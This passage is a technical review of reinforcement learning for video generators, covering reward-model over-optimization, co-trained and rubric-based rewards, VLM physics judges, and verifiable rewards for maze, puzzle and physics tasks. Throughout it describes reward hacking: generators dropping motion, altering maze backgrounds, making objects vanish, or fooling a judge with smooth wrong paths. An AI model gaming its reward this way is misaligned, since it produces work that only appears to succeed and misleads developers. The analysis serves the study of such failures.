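In the main experiment, the researchers trained the reward model on preference pairs and then froze it. They trained the generator on the reward while continuing its ordinary training on real videos to keep it from drifting.

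| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

These dynamic degrees mean that 49 of the 72 clips contained motion at the start and 20 at the end. Fu and colleagues measured the same untrained generator at 48.61, so the figures are comparable only within each paper. Subject consistency rose throughout, as expected when fewer clips contain motion. A developer who tracked only the reward and subject consistency would have seen steady progress and missed the loss of motion.

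The researchers compared generated and real clips at one noise level. The reward model scored the generated clips higher from the start, at 0.666 against 0.551, and by step 1,000 the scores were 0.781 and 0.540. The generated clips had clustered in a region of the reward model's features that contained almost no real video, where nearly everything scored highly. Gao and colleagues gave much the same explanation for over-optimization in text.

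Without the anchor, the videos collapsed much faster. The reward reached about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos were blurring by step 15, had grid-like patterns by step 24, and had collapsed by step 100.

The damage can also show up in imaging quality rather than motion. In another run with a frozen reward model, dynamic degree was still 67.06 at step 500, but imaging quality had dropped from 67.91 to 60.01.

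### Updating the reward model alongside the generator

CoRe keeps retraining the reward model on the generator's latest clips. In each round, the scoring layers take ten training steps and the generator takes one. The scoring layers learn from three kinds of clip: generated ones, good real ones, and real ones that someone has labelled as poor. Their loss is:

**loss = −log P(good real beats generated) − 0.5 × log P(good real beats poor real)**

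With only the first term, the reward model could learn to recognize real footage by an irrelevant detail, and the generator would learn to copy that detail. The other term forces the reward model to distinguish good footage from bad.

The generator's objective is also less demanding than usual, because the generator gets no further reward once its clip scores as high as a real clip for the same prompt. Its clips already scored that high on 44% of its steps. Another term in the objective pulls the clip's features towards those of the real clip, and the generator continues its ordinary training on real videos.

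These limits were essential because updating the reward model with fresh training data was not enough by itself. When the researchers updated the reward model but had the generator aim for a fixed high score, dynamic degree first rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20.

With the full method, the total score on VBench rose from 83.96 to 84.92 and dynamic degree from 68.06 to 86.72. The score on VBench-2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, rose from 56.3 to 58.03, mostly because the clips followed instructions better. Training took about two hours on four GPUs.

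The average of the six quality measures in Su and colleagues' main comparison rose from 81.38 to 84.05, but only because dynamic degree increased. The average of the other five fell by about half a point, with losses in imaging quality and subject consistency. No run in the paper's table of all runs has exactly these scores. The two closest have dynamic degrees of 81.9 and 84.7, and both have an imaging quality of about 61, compared with 64.4 in the main results.

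It's also unclear how long the method stays stable. CoRe's final objective started at step 400 and the evaluation was at step 600, so it ran for at most 200 steps. The frozen reward model was used for 1,000 steps, which gave it more time to fail. *SHIFT* (2026), an earlier method for improving motion, also updates its reward model against the generator.

### RewardVerse: a rubric for each prompt

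In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from a different problem: vision-language models give nearly every video the same score. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to score videos from 1 to 5, its scores averaged 4.75, and both videos got the same score in 182 of 240 pairs.

RewardVerse first writes a rubric from the prompt and the quality being judged, such as lighting or action, without seeing the video. The rubric lists several themes, with weights and scoring advice. The same model then scores the video on each theme by averaging the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it gives each rating. The reward is the average of the theme scores, weighted as the rubric specifies.

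Adding a rubric to an untrained model spread its scores out but didn't make them more accurate. With probability-weighted scores, accuracy on the 240 pairs fell from 79.5% to 75.4%. The researchers therefore trained the model to write and apply rubrics, using only 30 comparisons for each of 16 qualities.

RewardVerse's average correlation with human ratings was 0.554 on the ten qualities that every tested reward model could score, compared with 0.467 for the next best model and 0.384 for VideoReward. Its lead nearly disappeared on rank correlation, which considers only the order of the videos. RewardVerse averaged 0.446 and an older model, VideoScore2, averaged 0.427. On VideoGen-RewardBench, RewardVerse picked the clip with better visual quality 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for VideoReward, though VideoReward had far more training data of the same kind.

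The six earlier reward models were weakest on colour, with an average correlation of 0.16, and on action, with 0.23. They reached about 0.43 on lighting. RewardVerse did much better on colour and action, at about 0.50 and 0.57, but its rank correlation for rhythm was only 0.15.

A large general-purpose model can come slightly closer to human ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.593 with people's ratings across all 16 qualities when it had a rubric, and 0.490 without one. Even with the rubric, its scores account for only about 35% of the variation in people's ratings.

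Tang and colleagues also trained a larger generator, Wan2.2-A14B, on visual quality. Imaging quality rose from 0.640 to 0.653 with RewardVerse and to 0.648 with VideoReward, a very small difference. The effect was clearer on prompt matching, which rose from 0.428 to 0.446 with RewardVerse but fell to 0.392 with VideoReward.

### Can vision-language models judge physics?

Physical plausibility is among the hardest qualities for these judges to assess. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 vision-language models could find physics errors in generated videos that people had rated from 1 to 5 for physical common sense. When the models used a fixed checklist covering four areas of physics, their average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.239.

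The researchers suspected that a shared checklist covers things that some models can't detect. They had each model write free-form descriptions of the errors it found in 200 videos, and another model sorted the descriptions into categories. They then dropped or rewrote categories whose scores didn't track the human ratings. On 100 new videos, the average correlation with human ratings rose to 0.315, and all 16 models improved. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, rose from 0.346 to 0.484.

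With only 100 test videos, each model's figure is uncertain by about ±0.1, so the ranking of the models means little, though their overall level is more informative. The results also slightly overstate the judges' performance, because the researchers had used the 200 human-rated videos to fit a formula that converts each model's scores into predicted ratings. A developer using the raw scores as a reward might get worse results.

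### Six rewards at once

Developers use such judges anyway, alongside others. Ma, Liao and colleagues trained LingBot-Video, an open video model from the robotics company Robbyant, on six rewards:

| Reward | How it is scored |
|---|---|
| Visual quality | HPSv3 scores the frames |
| Text alignment | Qwen3.6-27B answers questions about who does what, and when |
| Dynamic degree | Qwen3.6-27B rates the amount of motion from 1 to 5 |
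| Motion coherence | a program estimates whether movement runs at natural speed or in slow motion |
| Human motion | a specially trained model looks for deformed hands, extra limbs and similar faults |
| Physical plausibility | a judge looks for objects that vanish, pass through each other or move without a cause, and checks that the task gets done |

Training normalizes each reward within a group of clips, then takes a weighted sum. A clip that gets better-looking frames by staying still therefore loses reward for dynamic degree, but the weights determine whether that loss outweighs the gain. As a further guard against reward hacking, a separate stage uses no reward model and instead treats a real video as the better example and the model's own clip for the same prompt as the worse one.

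LingBot-Video scored 0.620 on RBench, a test of robot videos, ahead of the best closed model listed, Wan 2.6, at 0.607. In blind comparisons, people preferred it to most open models but not to the strongest commercial ones. Both results compare finished models with different data and designs, so they can't show how much the six rewards contributed.

Ma and colleagues also used Physics-IQ Verified, a benchmark built from footage of 66 physical experiments. It measures how closely a model's continuation of a scene matches what really happened. LingBot-Video scored 40.4, and the next best open model, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, scored 39.5.

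## Wan-R1: video tasks with a checkable answer

Learned reward models for video predict what people would think of a clip. For a few kinds of video, a program can instead read the outcome from the frames and compare it with a known answer, much as RLVR does for text. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) used this approach to train a video model to show a ball travelling through a maze.

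### Scoring a path through a maze

The mazes come from VR-Bench, a test that Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built for *Reasoning via Video*. A solver finds the shortest path through each maze. The video model receives a picture of the maze and an instruction, then generates eight seconds of video. A tracking program follows the ball from frame to frame and compares its path with the solution at evenly spaced points, so the ball's speed makes no difference. The reward is:

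**reward = 0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × correct steps + 0.2 × unchanged maze**

Exact match is 1 if the ball follows the whole solution and 0 otherwise. The second term is the share of the solution that the ball completes before its first mistake. The third is the average share of background pixels that stay close to their original colour.

Suppose the solution has ten steps, the ball first goes wrong at step seven, and the maze scores 0.95 for staying unchanged. The first six steps are correct, so the reward is 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.49. Steps after the first mistake add nothing, even if the ball returns to the right path. A full solution with the same maze score gets 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.19 = 0.99.

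The third term is meant to stop the model from getting a high score for the path while altering the maze, for instance by removing walls in later frames, but its weight is small. On Sokoban puzzles, where the player pushes a box to a target, the average score for keeping the maze unchanged fell from 94.1% to 73.0% during training. That drop lowers the reward by about 0.04, less than the 0.05 gained from one more correct step on a ten-step path.

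### Better paths, but no more arrivals

Liu and colleagues started with a version of Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open video model with 5 billion parameters, that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on videos of solutions. They then used Flow-GRPO for reinforcement learning, generating eight videos per maze. Without the earlier fine-tuning, exact match stayed at 0% after reinforcement learning. The table shows percentages before and after reinforcement learning.

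| Maze type | Exact match | Ball reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3 → 61.1 | 76.4 → 75.0 |
| Irregular, with curved paths | 56.9 → 47.9 | 69.4 → 69.7 |
| Trap field, open ground with squares to avoid | 38.9 → 90.3 | 100 → 100 |
| 3D | 65.3 → 94.4 | 100 → 100 |
| Sokoban | 4.2 → 30.6 | 69.4 → 68.1 |

The ball reached the goal about as often as before, so the improvement was in its route. The figures for reaching the goal depend only on where the ball ends up, so they would include a ball that took a detour or passed through a wall.

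The paper describes Wan-R1 as better on every maze type, but it did worse on irregular mazes. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/72, which suggests 72 test mazes of each type. The loss on irregular mazes would then be six or seven mazes, which could be chance. But the loss appeared again in a separate experiment that used only easy mazes for training. Exact match in that experiment fell from 83.3% to 79.2% on easy irregular mazes, from 66.7% to 45.8% on medium ones and from 54.2% to 20.8% on hard ones. On hard 3D mazes, it rose from 4.2% to 91.7%.

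The model generalized poorly to other kinds of maze. After training on 3D mazes, it solved 94.4% of them exactly but none of the regular ones. With textures it had not seen in training, exact match was 79.2% on 3D mazes, well above the supervised model, but 0% on trap fields. The paper lists identical results for both new textures in every maze type, so one set may be a copying error.

### A judge that liked confident motion

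Liu and colleagues also replaced the program with a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether each video solved the maze. Exact match on regular mazes ended at 11.1%, compared with 33.3% for the supervised model. The judge gave high scores to videos in which the ball moved smoothly along a wrong path. In one example, it gave full marks to a video with visible glitches and output "no glitches, noise, or artifacts present".

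They tried only one judge, a small one, so a stronger one might do better. Wan and colleagues had earlier found that a vision-language model's ratings of rule-following agreed closely with people's preferences across nine video models. Such agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will work as a training reward, as Meta's experiment with text showed.

With exact match as the only reward, the model scored 58.3%, compared with 61.1% with partial credit added. Exact match alone therefore gained 25 points over the supervised model, an improvement the paper calls "limited". Partial credit probably mattered little because the model already solved a third of these mazes. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/3, all eight in a group fail only about 4% of the time. At Sokoban's starting rate of 4.2%, all eight would fail about 71% of the time, and those groups would give GRPO nothing to learn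 from.

### Checking the rules instead of one path

A maze may have several routes to the goal, and on an open trap field, going right and then up is as long as going up and then right. A reward based on one stored path gives no credit for steps along a different valid path. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking whether a path follows the rules. Its maze reward multiplies a score for connecting the start to the goal by a score for not crossing walls, so any legal route can earn the full reward.

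They also trained on Sokoban and on FlowFree, a puzzle in which the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't overlap. The table shows success rates in per cent on 1,000 test puzzles of each kind.

| Task | Supervised model | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1 | 69.0 | 72.2 |
| FlowFree | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Sokoban | 2.9 | 2.7 | 6.1 |

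The middle column is a useful control that Wan-R1 lacks, because it separates the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of training for longer. For mazes, about half of the improvement might have come from longer training alone.

Partial credit clearly helped on the hard puzzles. With a reward only for complete success, FlowFree stayed at about 2.5% after 1,000 steps, while mazes reached 72.9%, as good as with the full reward.

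Even a rule-checker has to read the puzzle from pixels. When Zhu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the model could produce implausible patterns that passed some of the checker's tests.

### Does matching a recording count as verification?

Liu and colleagues also trained a model to generate video of a robot's route through a real place, a task for which no solver can supply the answer. The recordings come from *Target-Bench* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which filmed 450 scenes with a four-legged robot. In each scene, an operator drove the robot straight towards a target such as a chair or a bicycle. The video model receives the first frame and a description of the target, and generates what the robot's camera would record on the way.

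A frozen vision network turns each frame of the generated and recorded videos into a list of numbers, and the reward measures how similar these are:

**reward = 0.5 × frame similarity + 0.2 × timing + 0.3 × endpoints**

Frame similarity is the average over corresponding frames. The timing term compares how much of the total visual change has happened by each moment in the two videos. The last term, the endpoint score, averages the similarity between the two first frames and the similarity between the two last frames. Since the model receives the real first frame as input, it gets half of the endpoint score with almost no work.

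To test the result, a separate program reconstructed the camera's path from each generated video. Wan-R1's paths were about half as far from the recorded route as the original model's, on average and at the endpoint.

If a bench stands in the way, however, the robot can pass it on either side. The operator chose one side, and a video that shows the robot passing on the other will usually get a lower reward, even if the robot arrives. Wang and colleagues treat each recording as a "rough reference rather than a single correct solution". Their benchmark allows for small departures within a corridor that extends at most half a metre to either side of the recorded route, but the training reward has no such corridor.

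Matching a recording is therefore closer to imitation than to verification. A high score is decent evidence that a route is good, but a good route can score low if it differs from the recording. Most errors should be false negatives of this kind, which make the policy less likely to use valid alternatives. The direct driving style reduces this problem, because most sensible routes to a visible target will look similar. The reward also relies on a neural network to measure similarity, and a policy might learn to exploit that network, although the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

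### Real and simulated physics

A recording works better as an answer key when physics allows only one outcome. *PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for rigid objects, whose starting position and velocity determine their later path under Newton's laws. The model is given the first five frames of a collision, a swinging pendulum, a fall or a rolling object, so it can estimate the velocity before continuing the video. Spin and friction also affect the path and are harder to see, but far fewer continuations are possible than for a robot choosing its route.

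A tracking network finds the object's centre in each frame, and the reward falls as its average distance from the recorded path grows. With this reward alone, the model tended to generate simple straight motion without collisions, so the researchers gave extra weight to frames around a collision. This only reduced the average distance from 15.4 to 15.0, so the evidence that collisions improved comes mainly from example videos. Reinforcement learning itself reduced the average distance much more, from 46.3 after supervised fine-tuning alone to 17.3, and a further change to the training method brought it to 15.0.

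A single picture gives the model much less information, because it doesn't show how fast anything is moving. In *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) start from one picture and a prompt. Their system, CoDance, jointly trains a vision-language model that rewrites the prompt to describe the expected physics and a generator that makes the video. The rewards measure how closely each video matches a real continuation in where and when things move, and in how the distances between tracked points change. The researchers acknowledge that a different but plausible continuation can get a lower score.

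CoDance raised its base model's score on Physics-IQ Verified from 34.8 to 48.3. The best competing model in the comparison, PhiZero, scored 40.6. Part of CoDance's reward uses the benchmark's own measures, so this result alone could overstate the improvement. A better test used the trained video model, without further changes, to help a robot plan its actions on two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. The robot can succeed at these tasks without copying a particular video. Its average success rate rose from 14.0% to 41.5%.

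#### Measuring acceleration

Another approach is to test a physical law directly. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, use the fact that a thrown, falling or sliding object has roughly constant acceleration when the forces on it don't change. Their program estimates how far things move between frames and applies this test to three consecutive velocities:

**error = next velocity − 2 × current velocity + previous velocity**

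An object that moves at 2, then 4, then 6 pixels per frame has an error of 6 − 8 + 2 = 0. If the last velocity is 9 instead, the error is 3. The test accepts any constant acceleration, including zero, so an object that drifts upwards at a steady speed passes too.

A missing object also passes this check, and when the researchers trained with the motion reward alone, the model made objects vanish. They solved the problem by adding a second reward for similarity to a simulated video of the same scene, so the method again depends on a reference. With both rewards, the error in the object's position fell by 12% and the error in its acceleration by 8%. With the motion reward alone, the acceleration error fell by 24%, so the version that made objects disappear looked better on that measure.

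Simulators can produce references with little manual work. Le and colleagues generated 50,000 training videos, while Zhang and colleagues had only about 700 clips, some of them game footage, in which someone had marked the objects by hand. But the simulated videos cover five simple motions, filmed by a fixed camera against a still background.

### How much of ordinary video can a program check?

These methods cover very little of what people ask video generators to make. The survey by Li and colleagues lists following instructions, coherence over time, realistic motion, visual quality and safety as goals for generated video. Maze and puzzle checks test whether a video follows one narrow kind of instruction, and physics checks test some kinds of motion. None of these checks measures whether a video is attractive or whether a person's expression suits the scene.

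Suppose someone asks for a video of a chef tossing a pancake in a crowded kitchen. If the camera stays still, a program could estimate whether the pancake's acceleration is roughly constant while it is in the air. The program would need a learned detector to find the pancake, and it would not assess the chef, the crowd or the lighting. Comparing the video with a recording of a real chef wouldn't help much either, because the generated chef could toss the pancake differently and still be convincing.

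Liu and colleagues deliberately limit their method to tasks where success can be strictly defined. Videos that help robots plan are a more promising case than films or advertisements, because a program can often check whether the robot completed its task. Hu and colleagues used the task's outcome only to test CoDance, but as a training reward it could give credit for any sequence of movements that completes the task.
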